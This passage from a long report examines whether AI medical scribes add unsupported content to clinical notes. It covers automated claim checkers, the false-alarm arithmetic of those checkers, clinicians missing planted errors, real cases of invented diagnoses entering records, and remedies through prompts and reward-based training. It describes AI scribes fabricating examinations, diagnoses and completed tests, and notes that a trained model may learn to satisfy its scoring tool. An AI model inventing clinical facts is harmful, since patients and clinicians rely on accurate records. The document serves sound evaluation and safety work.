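| Fine-tune the same model on notes without unspoken findings or later events | Lines (d) and (e) become rarer, which points to the training examples |
| Delete line (b) from the draft and have the model write the Plan again | Line (c) usually disappears, which points to likely next words |
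| Keep the call the same but allow "not examined" under Objective | Line (d) usually disappears, which points to the template |
| Train two copies of a model, one on raters who reward fullness and one on raters who check the source | The first copy adds line (b) more often, which points to preference training |
| Run the same model with the billing and insights features on, then off | Line (b) is more common with them on, which points to product design |

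Each comparison would need many consultations and many drafts of each, because a model can write a different note each time it receives the same transcript. Researchers outside the company could make the second and third changes with any model that accepts their instructions. The last change requires access to the supplier's settings. The other changes require retraining, and only a developer or a well-equipped laboratory could retrain a large model.

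## Can software detect the additions?

Software can flag many of the statements in a note that the source does not support, and it finds additions far more reliably than omissions. But most statements in a note are supported, so even a fairly accurate checker can flag more supported statements than unsupported ones.

### Checking a note claim by claim

In the standard method, the software splits the output into claims, finds the source passages most relevant to each claim, and checks whether those passages support it.

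*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares each claim in a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's health record. It gives each claim one of three verdicts: supported, not supported (the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it) or not addressed (the record does not mention it). One AI-written summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The checker found nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason, so it marked the claim "not supported".

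The splitting can go wrong. Another summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions they had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The software turned this into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection. The search can also miss the right passage, which makes a sound claim look unsupported. VeriFact's verdicts agreed more closely with clinicians' when the team raised the number of facts it retrieved for each claim from five to 50. A phone call is short enough for a model to read the whole transcript, so software that checks consultation notes can skip the search.

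On the invented telephone note, the method should give these results:

| Line | Claims | Closest passages in the call | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One-month history of fatigue and polydipsia | A month of tiredness; a month of excessive thirst | The patient describes both | Supported |
| (b) Suspected type 2 diabetes | The doctor suspects diabetes; it is type 2 | The symptoms and the request for a blood test | Depends on the checker's instructions |
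| (c) Dietary advice given | The doctor gave advice about food | None | Not addressed |
| (d) Chest clear | The doctor examined the chest; it was clear | None | Not addressed |
| (e) Blood test done | The test has taken place | The doctor asks the patient to book one | Not supported |

Lines (c) and (d) should be easy to detect because nothing in the call resembles them. Line (e) is a little harder because a poor checker might match "blood test" in the note with "blood test" in the call and ignore the tense.

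Also giving the checker the patient's record could make line (d) harder to check. If a doctor wrote "chest clear" after a visit last month, the record appears to support the same words today. VeriFact attaches a date to every fact it retrieves, but sorting the facts by date made little difference to its results, and the team suspects that the model made little use of timing.

### Small checkers and LLM judges

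Some checkers are small models trained only to decide whether one text supports another. *MiniCheck* (Tang, 2024) used GPT-4 to write realistic examples of factual errors and trained a model on them. The model had only 770 million parameters but matched GPT-4's accuracy.

LLM judges follow written instructions, so a user can change the rule they apply without retraining them. They can also score a whole document. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that rated summaries of health records in 22 seconds each, while a physician took about ten minutes. Its ratings agreed closely with the physicians' ratings. However, a doctor can't tell from an overall rating which line to delete.

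In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer any yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. They now hold the top places on LLM-AggreFact, the main public test of claim checking, which has 29,320 claims from 11 collections. The test uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

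The best scores are just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their system, which combines the answers of three models, scored 79.51%, effectively tied with the best single model at 79.45%. They sell the system, but they have published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recalculate the score.

They also compared their system with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims. They do not name the models.

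| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The general model and decision model A differ by about one point in balanced accuracy, but the general model catches more unsupported claims and wrongly flags about twice as many supported ones.

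None of the 11 collections consists of clinical notes. The closest are two sets of conversation summaries, one of media interviews and one of public meetings. Decision model A accepted more than 97% of the supported claims in both, but caught only 47% of the unsupported claims about interviews and 65% of those about meetings. GauntletScore caught 58% of the unsupported claims about interviews and 73% of those about meetings. If these rates held for scribes, either checker would miss many additions.

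### Agreement with clinicians on 93.2% of statements

VeriFact has the most impressive medical result. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the final version of the study, which covers 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries of their stay, one by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1. The team split the summaries into 13,070 statements, and three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's record. The team treated the majority verdict as the correct answer, and other clinicians settled the cases where all three disagreed.

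According to *One note in three*, the best version of the checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements from the AI-written summaries. The clinicians' highest rate of agreement with one another was 88.5%, which makes the software look better than a clinician.

The comparison favours the software, though, because the 93.2% measures agreement with a majority verdict, which evens out individual mistakes, while the 88.5% measures agreement between individuals. The earlier version of the study gives separate results for whole sentences and for short claims containing one fact each. On short claims from AI-written summaries, the checker agreed with the majority 88.8% of the time, almost the same as the clinicians' 88.5% agreement with one another.

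Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker detects additions. Llama wrote its summaries from the same records that the checker used, so most statements were supported, and a checker could score well by accepting nearly every statement.

The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. When at least one of them marked a statement from an AI-written summary as unsupported, agreement was only about a third, roughly what we would expect if one clinician usually objected and the other two did not. Selecting statements with at least one objection is bound to lower agreement, but the correct answers are still least certain for the statements a checker is meant to find.

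The checker also had trouble distinguishing inventions from distortions. One of its best versions never labelled a sentence from an AI-written summary "not addressed". It tended to use "not supported" instead, which would still alert a doctor, but the doctor would not know whether the record contradicts the statement or never mentions it.

Agreement was lower for the summaries doctors wrote, at about 79% even when the team merged the two negative verdicts. Those doctors had spoken to patients and colleagues and read notes that were missing from the data. The same problem would arise if a scribe's checker ran after the doctor edited the draft, because it would flag true details the doctor had added from memory. It makes more sense to check the draft before the doctor edits it.

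### Why additions are easier to find than omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted flaw. The flaw was an addition or alteration in 202 pairs and a missing fact in 293. The notes came from 112 consultations, and the judges could read the transcript.

The researchers built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. Each judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked for missing information. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers used either a single attempt or the combined result of eight. A judge's result is the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

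The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The gap remained in a repeat of the test in which two of the judges used a model from Google's Gemini family. It also appeared in the judge that Composo, the researchers' company, uses in its own evaluation work. That judge scored 0.89 on added or altered content and 0.52 on omissions, a result Composo had little to gain from publishing.

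The judge can check an addition by searching the transcript for it, but can't search for an omission because the note contains no words to look up. Fox and colleagues therefore had the software list the facts in the transcript and check whether the note contained each one. The best method using this approach flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. This was an improvement, but it still missed most notes with omissions.

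Such a list is much less useful for detecting additions, whether software or a human reviewer uses it. One system that rated notes by how many of the listed facts they contained scored only 0.66 on added or altered content. A hospital that relies on such a score needs a separate check for additions.

A judge's score of 0.94 reflects how well it rated flawed notes below their clean copies. A hospital has no clean copies, so the score does not show what share of notes with additions a judge would find there. Fox and colleagues also tested one of the better judges on 300 single medical texts that physicians had labelled. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of those with an error. The judge had no source to compare these texts with, so it had to rely on medical knowledge alone. It would probably do better with a transcript, but the study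 does not report how many additions it would catch in single notes.

### The checker needs a rule for inferences

To judge line (b), "Suspected type 2 diabetes", a checker needs a rule for when a diagnosis based on symptoms is acceptable. Finding every mention of thirst and tiredness will not supply that rule. An LLM judge needs it in its instructions, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* found that the choice of rule can change the results a great deal. A small checker has learned its rule from labelled examples, so a hospital that wants a different rule may have to retrain it.

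In one example, VeriFact checked a summary that said the patient had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. It marked the claim as not supported because the passages it retrieved described extensive heart problems but did not mention cardiomyopathy. A judge allowed to accept reasonable inferences might have passed the claim, which would have been a mistake if the patient's heart trouble had another cause.

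Checkers can be too strict about wording. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine a sample of GauntletScore's mistakes on claims from Wikipedia. In most of them, GauntletScore rejected a fair paraphrase or did not confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. A checker this strict might flag line (a) because the patient never said "polydipsia".

The software could instead label inferences separately and show the doctor the symptoms they are based on. The doctor could then say whether they had suspected diabetes. But the checker would still have to separate inferences from fabrications, and clinicians do not always agree on that either.

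### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1.47% of claims are unsupported, the rate per sentence that Asgari and colleagues found. Suppose too that a detector catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 claims:

- 147 are unsupported, and the detector flags 132 of them.
- 9,853 are supported, and the detector flags 493 of them.

The share of flags that are right is:

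132 ÷ (132 + 493) ≈ 0.21

Only about one flag in five is right. A note with 29 claims would have 1.8 flags on average, and 1.4 of them would be false alarms.

Most flags are false alarms because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 67 to one. Catching every unsupported claim would raise the share of correct flags from 21% to only 23%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 57%.

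The next table repeats the calculation with rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured on the full test. The rates come from other kinds of text, so the results only illustrate what might happen with clinical notes.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 90% | 5% | 21% |
| Assumed detector with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 57% |
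| Decision model A, average of 11 collections | 66.6% | 10.9% | 8% |
| Decision model A, interview summaries only | 47.1% | 2.3% | 23% |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 collections | 77.2% | 18.1% | 6% |

GauntletScore has the highest balanced accuracy on the leaderboard but the lowest share of correct flags in this table. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate of missed unsupported claims and the rate of false alarms, as if half of all claims were unsupported. A hospital with mostly accurate notes should give more weight to the false-alarm rate than the leaderboard does.

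The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unsupported claims are. The rate from Augnito's more lenient judge was 9.1%. At that rate, nearly two in three of the assumed detector's flags would be correct.

False-alarm rates from a test may not hold for real notes. When Fox and colleagues ran their two best omission checkers on 261 notes by commercial scribes instead of the constructed notes, the false-alarm rates rose from 2.7% to 22.4% and from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of those flags were probably correct, because the supposedly clean notes had only passed the strict panel in *One note in three*. Even so, a hospital would need to reset the threshold using its own notes.

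### The cardiology audit

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) manually checked the flags raised by an automated checker. One model answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. The checker, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from European guidelines and raised 606 flags.

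| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

This test used question answering rather than summarisation, and the model that wrote the answers never saw the guidelines, so the rates do not apply directly to scribes, which work from a recording. But the results fit the calculation above. The paper's totals imply that the checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of sound claims, yet fewer than half of its flags marked real errors.

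Many of the 606 flags are repeats, because the researchers ran each question three times and checked each answer with four search methods. The flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors and 75 were the checker's mistakes.

The checker also missed errors. A physician reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 in total. The checker may have missed more errors than it caught, although the total missed could be anywhere from 95 to 963.

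A second, stronger model reviewed the same evidence and repeated 113 of the checker's 235 false alarms. Keeping only the flags that both models raised would remove about half of the false alarms but also lose 50 of the 284 real errors. Of the accepted claims in the physician's sample, three of the 11 that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. These numbers are small, but a reviewer with little time should probably start with the disputed claims.

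The system also rewrote the claims it had flagged, which sometimes made a correct answer wrong. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. Software that automatically corrected a clinical note could do similar damage, for instance by deleting the mention of thirst from line (a) because it did not recognise "polydipsia".

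## Do clinicians catch the additions before they sign?

Most hospitals and practices rely on the clinician to remove additions before signing the note. The limited evidence suggests that clinicians miss many errors. In the most relevant experiment, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts they reviewed, although these were replies to patients' messages, not clinical notes. There is more data on how heavily clinicians edit scribes' drafts, but it does not show how many errors they catch.

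### How much do clinicians edit?

The Californian pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* produced editing data as well as error reports. The scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted in 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

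To calculate a catch rate, we would need to know how many errors each draft contained and how many remained after editing. The pilot collected error reports separately, through the survey of 356 drafts, and did not match them to the edits. Physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the surveyed drafts. If the same rate applied to the 960 notes, anywhere from none to all of the hallucinations could have been in the notes that nobody edited.

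The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how carefully a doctor checked the note. Deleting "Chest clear" from a 200-word note changes 1% of the words, while a doctor could rewrite every sentence in their own style and still leave that finding in. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes, far more than the family doctors did, but reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they assessed. They were presumably editing for style or adding detail.

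Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found similar editing habits among 79 clinicians in Hawaii who tried Abridge's scribe for three months. The clinicians rated 494 notes and said how much they had edited each one. They reported changing nothing in 21.1% of the notes and less than a quarter of the text in 83.6%, a figure that includes the unchanged notes. They gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy. But because the clinicians rated their own notes, an addition they overlooked would not have lowered the rating.

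Frequent users of the scribe in Hawaii spent an average of 5.6 minutes on notes per appointment, down from 7.1 minutes before the pilot. Their notes grew by 7% to about 6,100 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading that much text takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. Some of it probably came from the health record and did not need rereading, but the clinicians still had little time to compare every sentence with what had happened during the appointment.

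### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure how often clinicians catch errors by giving them drafts with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors.

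On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each flawed draft, and the average was just over 13, so the four drafts must have been about equally hard to catch. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The catch rate for scribes could be higher or lower. The physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, whereas a doctor reviewing a scribe's note can remember the visit. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive the reply, so they may have taken less care than usual. But a clinical note is usually longer than a reply to a message, and a doctor may not review it until the end of a full clinic. *One note in three* counted errors only in drafts, so it gives no catch rate for its three scribes, and it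 calls a study of what reviewers catch the obvious next step.

An added diagnosis may be harder to reject than a factual error because of anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested a similar effect with breast scans. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

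| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so incorrect ones may not account for the whole gap between the columns. But even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the scans in front of them. A doctor who reads "Suspected type 2 diabetes" before forming an opinion is in a similar position. The experiment is less relevant to "Chest clear", because the doctor only has to remember whether the examination took place.

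Clinicians did better in a study of electrocardiograms cited by *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine. They accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. However, a doctor who suspects an error in an electrocardiogram can look at the tracing again, while a doctor reviewing a scribe's note may have only their memory to check it against.

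### Are plausible additions harder to notice?

A doctor skimming a note will probably stop at a patient called "Gemzar" or a temperature of 13.7°C, but an invented "chest clear" looks routine. To catch it, the doctor has to remember that they did not listen to this patient's chest. That is easy just after a phone call, but harder at the end of a clinic in which they listened to a dozen other patients' chests.

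This explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is indirect. *One note in three* expects reviewers to miss fluent errors most often, but states that this is an inference from what the errors look like. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident, fluent text makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. The message experiment did not compare plausible errors with garbled ones, so it cannot settle the question either. To test the explanation, researchers would need to plant both kinds of error in the same notes, matched for clinical importance, and count how many of each the doctors removed.

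### Do clinicians check less as scribes improve?

Delegates at an MHRA workshop warned of a "reliance bias", meaning that clinicians check less carefully as a product proves reliable. The mammogram experiment fits this concern because the researchers used ten correct suggestions to build up trust before introducing errors. But every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first, so we cannot tell how much difference they made.

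The pilots in California and Hawaii lasted two and three months, and neither reported whether clinicians edited less over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of notes that nobody edits, as an early sign of less careful review. A rise would need investigating, but it could also mean that the scribe had improved or that doctors had stopped correcting its style.

A better scribe could be safer even if doctors check its drafts less carefully. Suppose 11.5% of drafts contain an addition and the doctor catches two-thirds of them. About 3.8% of signed notes would then contain one. If a new version cuts the rate in drafts to 1.15% but the doctor now catches only a third, the share of signed notes with an addition falls to about 0.8%, which is twice what it would be if the doctor still caught two-thirds.

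### Additions that reached the record

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. According to *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026), the urologist later wrote to Green's family doctor that Green was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. Green had never taken them. She found the claim when she read the letter after surgery for kidney stones.

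Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect the case. After she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist could not establish how the mention of mushrooms got into the letter, but thought the error came from dictation or transcription. If so, the software may have mistranscribed a word instead of fabricating the drug use. It is also unclear whether the software linked the mushrooms to the bleeding. If it did, it added an inference to a false fact, and the two together would have looked more convincing than either alone.

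Patients in England have also found errors that staff missed. Healthwatch, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 stories from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026). One patient recognised an incorrect diagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. The patient called the experience "very traumatising".

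In August, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported four more of the watchdog's cases, only one of which is clearly an addition:

| In the record or letter | What had happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor told the patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant | The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it | Addition |
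| The patient had demyelination, a form of nerve damage | The test result was "null demyelination" | Wrong output |
| The name of one drug | The doctor had prescribed another with a similar name | Wrong output |
| Nothing about a repeat prescription for migraine medication | The consultant had told the patient to ask for one | Omission |

The 44 stories can't be used to estimate an error rate because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch also received praise for scribes, including from a patient who said their clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes cause more inaccuracies than clinicians do when writing their own notes.

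The most alarming case involved a document summariser rather than a scribe. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The AI summary in his record omitted the tonsillitis and instead listed type 2 diabetes, several medicines with doses, and chest pain from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City".

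A nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and she and the patient looked through his record together. A health service representative said that a member of staff had spotted the mistake when the summary first came in, but had become distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". The case shows that a reviewer who notices an addition must still remove it and save the right file. It also shows that even an absurd address may not keep an error out of the record.

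Sometimes nobody reviews the text. *AI scribes in practice*, from the Australian medical defence organisation Avant, reports a clinician's account of a letter that wrongly said a patient had epilepsy because the word "not" was missing. The letter ended with "dictated not sighted", meaning that the sender had not read it. Other clinicians told Avant that they had found content in their notes that had not been discussed, so review does catch some additions.

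These cases prove that additions get past reviewers, but they can't show how often, because the news rarely covers additions that doctors delete before signing and can't cover those that nobody notices.

Patients can't be relied on to catch additions that clinicians miss. In a YouGov poll for Healthwatch, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably had no scribe, but patients who don't know that software drafted a letter have less reason to check it. Some additions are also harder for patients to spot than others. Green knew she had never taken mushrooms, but a patient who reads "Suspected type 2 diabetes" will probably assume the doctor suspects it.

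### Who is responsible?

Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that American clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not they used AI. There were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Claims can take years, and many settle privately, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that additions have done no harm.

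Australian practitioners also have to know what kind of product they are using. *Case studies*, from Ahpra, Australia's health practitioner regulator, includes a scenario in which an AI scribe adds a plausible diagnosis to a referral letter. Ahpra warns that some practitioners may assume the product only takes notes, but suggesting a diagnosis makes it a medical device. Ahpra also expects practitioners to check that transcripts are accurate.

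It makes sense to hold the clinician responsible because, apart from the patient, the clinician is often the only person who knows what happened in the consultation. A clear rule to that effect also discourages doctors from signing notes they have not read.

But if most physicians miss the same error, blaming whoever signed the note will do little to prevent the next one. In the London case, the health service representative called the false record a "one-off case of human error". Another health service employee replied that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both have a point. The member of staff saved the wrong file, but that file would not have contained a false diabetes diagnosis if the software had summarised the document correctly.

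*Off the record*, a report from the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, calls for vendors, medical practices and clinicians to share accountability. Healthwatch wants clarity about who is liable, and says regulators also have a part to play. Sharing responsibility makes sense because suppliers and practices can do things that even a conscientious doctor can't. A supplier can measure how often its scribe adds diagnoses across thousands of notes, and a practice decides how much time doctors have to check them.

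### Where to look before signing

The errors in *One note in three* were concentrated in certain parts of the note, and the researchers recommend that clinicians read these closely:

- **Allergies and medicines.** Does the list match what people said, including the doses? Does the note state an allergy status that nobody established?
- **Examinations.** Could this consultation have included the examination in the note?
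- **Identity.** If the health record did not supply the patient's name and sex, did anyone establish them?
- **The spoken diagnosis.** If the clinician told the patient what they thought was wrong, is that in the note?
- **Plans recorded as done.** Does the note record a test or prescription as completed when the clinician only proposed it?

The first four items on the list cover most of the errors that the study's reviewing models rated highly important. The researchers included the fifth because they think their count missed many errors of that kind. The list is based on errors made by three scribes that had no access to patient records. The researchers did not test whether doctors who use the list catch more errors.

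In the invented telephone note, the question about examinations would catch "Chest clear" and the one about plans would catch "Blood test done". None of the five questions would catch "Dietary advice given" or "Suspected type 2 diabetes". The question about diagnosis is meant to find a diagnosis the scribe left out, so a doctor looking for additions also has to ask whether they reached the diagnosis and gave the advice recorded in the note.

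## What reduces additions, and what does it cost?

Doctors would have less to catch before signing if scribes made fewer additions. Developers can try to reduce additions by changing the instructions, the training, the inputs or the checks that follow the first draft. No remedy that researchers have tested removes additions altogether, and some that reduce omissions seem to introduce new additions.

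### Instructions and templates

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to add anything, and to give it something to write under any heading the consultation did not cover. Asgari and colleagues changed their instructions to GPT-4 step by step and had doctors count the errors in 25 notes each time.

| Set-up | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
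| Revised structured prompt | 1 major, minor not stated | 10 | 74 |
| Structured prompt, with facts extracted first | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
| Output as labelled data fields, first version | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Output as labelled data fields, last version | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

Both structured prompts told the model not to add anything that was not in the transcript, and to write "NOT MENTIONED" if there was nothing to report. The revised prompt let the model leave out empty sections and mark a problem's status as unknown. It also had a different template and a longer list of style rules, so we cannot tell which change helped.

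The fall in omissions is too large to be due to chance, but a fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. The experiments also can't show how much the ban on additions helped, because both versions included it. Compared with the company's original prompt, the revised one produced fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

Successive changes to the data-field prompts eliminated major omissions without increasing hallucinations. But a new method that used templates to produce customised notes led to more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than the revised structured prompt.

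The same instructions can also work well for one model and badly for another. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) tested several Claude and Llama models by having them write notes from a simulated ward round. Two doctors divided the round into separate clinical facts and checked each one. With the first version of the instructions, additions made up between 0.55% and 5.85% of the facts, depending on the model. The second version, which the researchers wrote to reduce omissions, raised one model's accuracy from 57% to 61% and lowered another's from 66% to 43%. Each figure comes from a single note, so some of the variation may be luck. The mixed results do fit the experiment on science summaries, in which a request to avoid inaccuracies helped one model and had the opposite effect on the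 other five.

The researchers also divided the Plan into a subsection for each organ system so the models would overlook fewer problems. The models then sometimes wrote plans for hormonal or blood disorders that the team had not discussed. One note stated "No transfusion indicated at present", although nobody had mentioned a transfusion. This is some of the best evidence that headings with nothing to put under them encourage additions, though the researchers did not count how many additions the new subsections caused.

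With the instructions settled, the researchers compared two versions of Claude on five simulated rounds:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of note | 535 words | 1,094 words |
| Facts omitted | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Facts added | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Facts recorded accurately | 69.1% | 80.3% |

The newer model omitted less than half as much as the older one but added three times as much, though with only five rounds, the rise in additions was not statistically significant. Its notes were twice as long, and the longest ones tended to contain the most additions, which suggests that some of the extra length was invented. The longer notes also give a doctor more to read when looking for invented content.

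### What a strict rule leaves out

*A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a scribe used by telehealth clinicians. The model may include only diagnoses that someone explicitly mentioned during the visit. If no diagnosis was mentioned, it must write "Patient was not provided a diagnosis".

This rule would remove line (b), "Suspected type 2 diabetes", from the invented note. It would also remove a diagnosis that the doctor only hinted at. Suppose there were three versions of the call, which differ only in how the doctor asks for the blood test:

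| What the doctor says | Assessment if the model may infer | Assessment if someone must name the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like you to have a blood test." | Suspected type 2 diabetes | No diagnosis given |
| "I'd like to check your blood sugar." | Suspected type 2 diabetes | No diagnosis given |
| "I wonder if this is diabetes, so let's do a blood test." | Suspected type 2 diabetes | Suspected diabetes |

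In the first version, the strict rule correctly leaves out diabetes, because the doctor may have been thinking of anaemia or a thyroid problem. In the second, the doctor has almost certainly thought of diabetes, but the rule still leaves it out. *Beyond Literal Summarization* warns about this kind of loss. In the third, the rule avoids adding "type 2", which the doctor did not say.

The second version loses less if the Plan keeps the doctor's reason for the test. If it reads "Blood test to check blood sugar", the next clinician can see what the doctor was looking for, and the note doesn't attribute a diagnosis to the doctor. A developer could therefore ban inferred diagnoses and also require the model to record any reason the doctor gave for a test or treatment.

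The strict rule also has a gap, because it depends on whether someone mentioned the diagnosis. A patient saying "My sister thinks it's diabetes" might be enough to put diabetes in the Assessment.

### Training on faithful text

Developers can also change the examples that a model learns from. Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned doctors' summaries before training Llama 2 on them, which made the model more faithful with little change in omissions. But people had to clean the summaries by hand, which would be expensive for thousands of examples.

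Seethakantha and colleagues automated that work. A detector marked doubtful passages in a model's draft, and the model revised them. Training Llama 3.1 to prefer these revisions cut its unsupported facts by two-thirds, as counted by clinicians who did not know which version had written each summary. In smaller tests with one clinician, errors fell from 26 to 13 for another Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3.

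The team did not count omissions, but the main model's summaries received higher ratings for relevance after training (3.90 out of five, compared with 3.23). The model therefore probably did not become more faithful just by leaving out useful content.

A model can easily learn to avoid additions by writing very little, since a note with one true sentence contains no errors. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, avoided this by rewarding faithfulness and completeness together. For each conversation, a small Llama model wrote three notes, and GPT-4o helped to score them:

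reward = 10 × 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of claims in the note that the conversation supports, and R is the share of claims in the conversation that the note includes. If either is close to zero, the reward is too. Training then made the model more likely to write notes like those that scored above the average of the three.

| Test conversations | Claims supported, before and after | Claims included, before and after |
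|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 84.4% → 89.9% | 64.6% → 69.2% |
| A different collection | 88.6% → 90.8% | 65.2% → 69.7% |

Training reduced both unsupported claims and omissions. However, the researchers used the same scoring tool in training and in the test, so the model may have learned to score well on it. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it counted fewer hallucinations in the later notes but preferred the two sets about equally for factual accuracy. The researchers all worked for Oracle Health, which sells health record software.

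Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, used similar rewards to train a small Gemma 4 model on synthetic Thai consultations. The trained model matched the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro for faithfulness and beat it by more than ten percentage points for completeness. An LLM judge did the scoring and treated inferred content as an error, so a model could not score well by adding plausible diagnoses. Most of this team also work for Looloo Health, a company in the field.

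These results come from several teams and model families, so together they are more convincing than any one alone. But the models were small, and nobody has published a comparable test on a scribe that doctors can buy.

### Writing from extracted facts

Another method is to have the model list the facts in a conversation before it writes the note. If the model uses only that list, the note should not include an examination that never happened.

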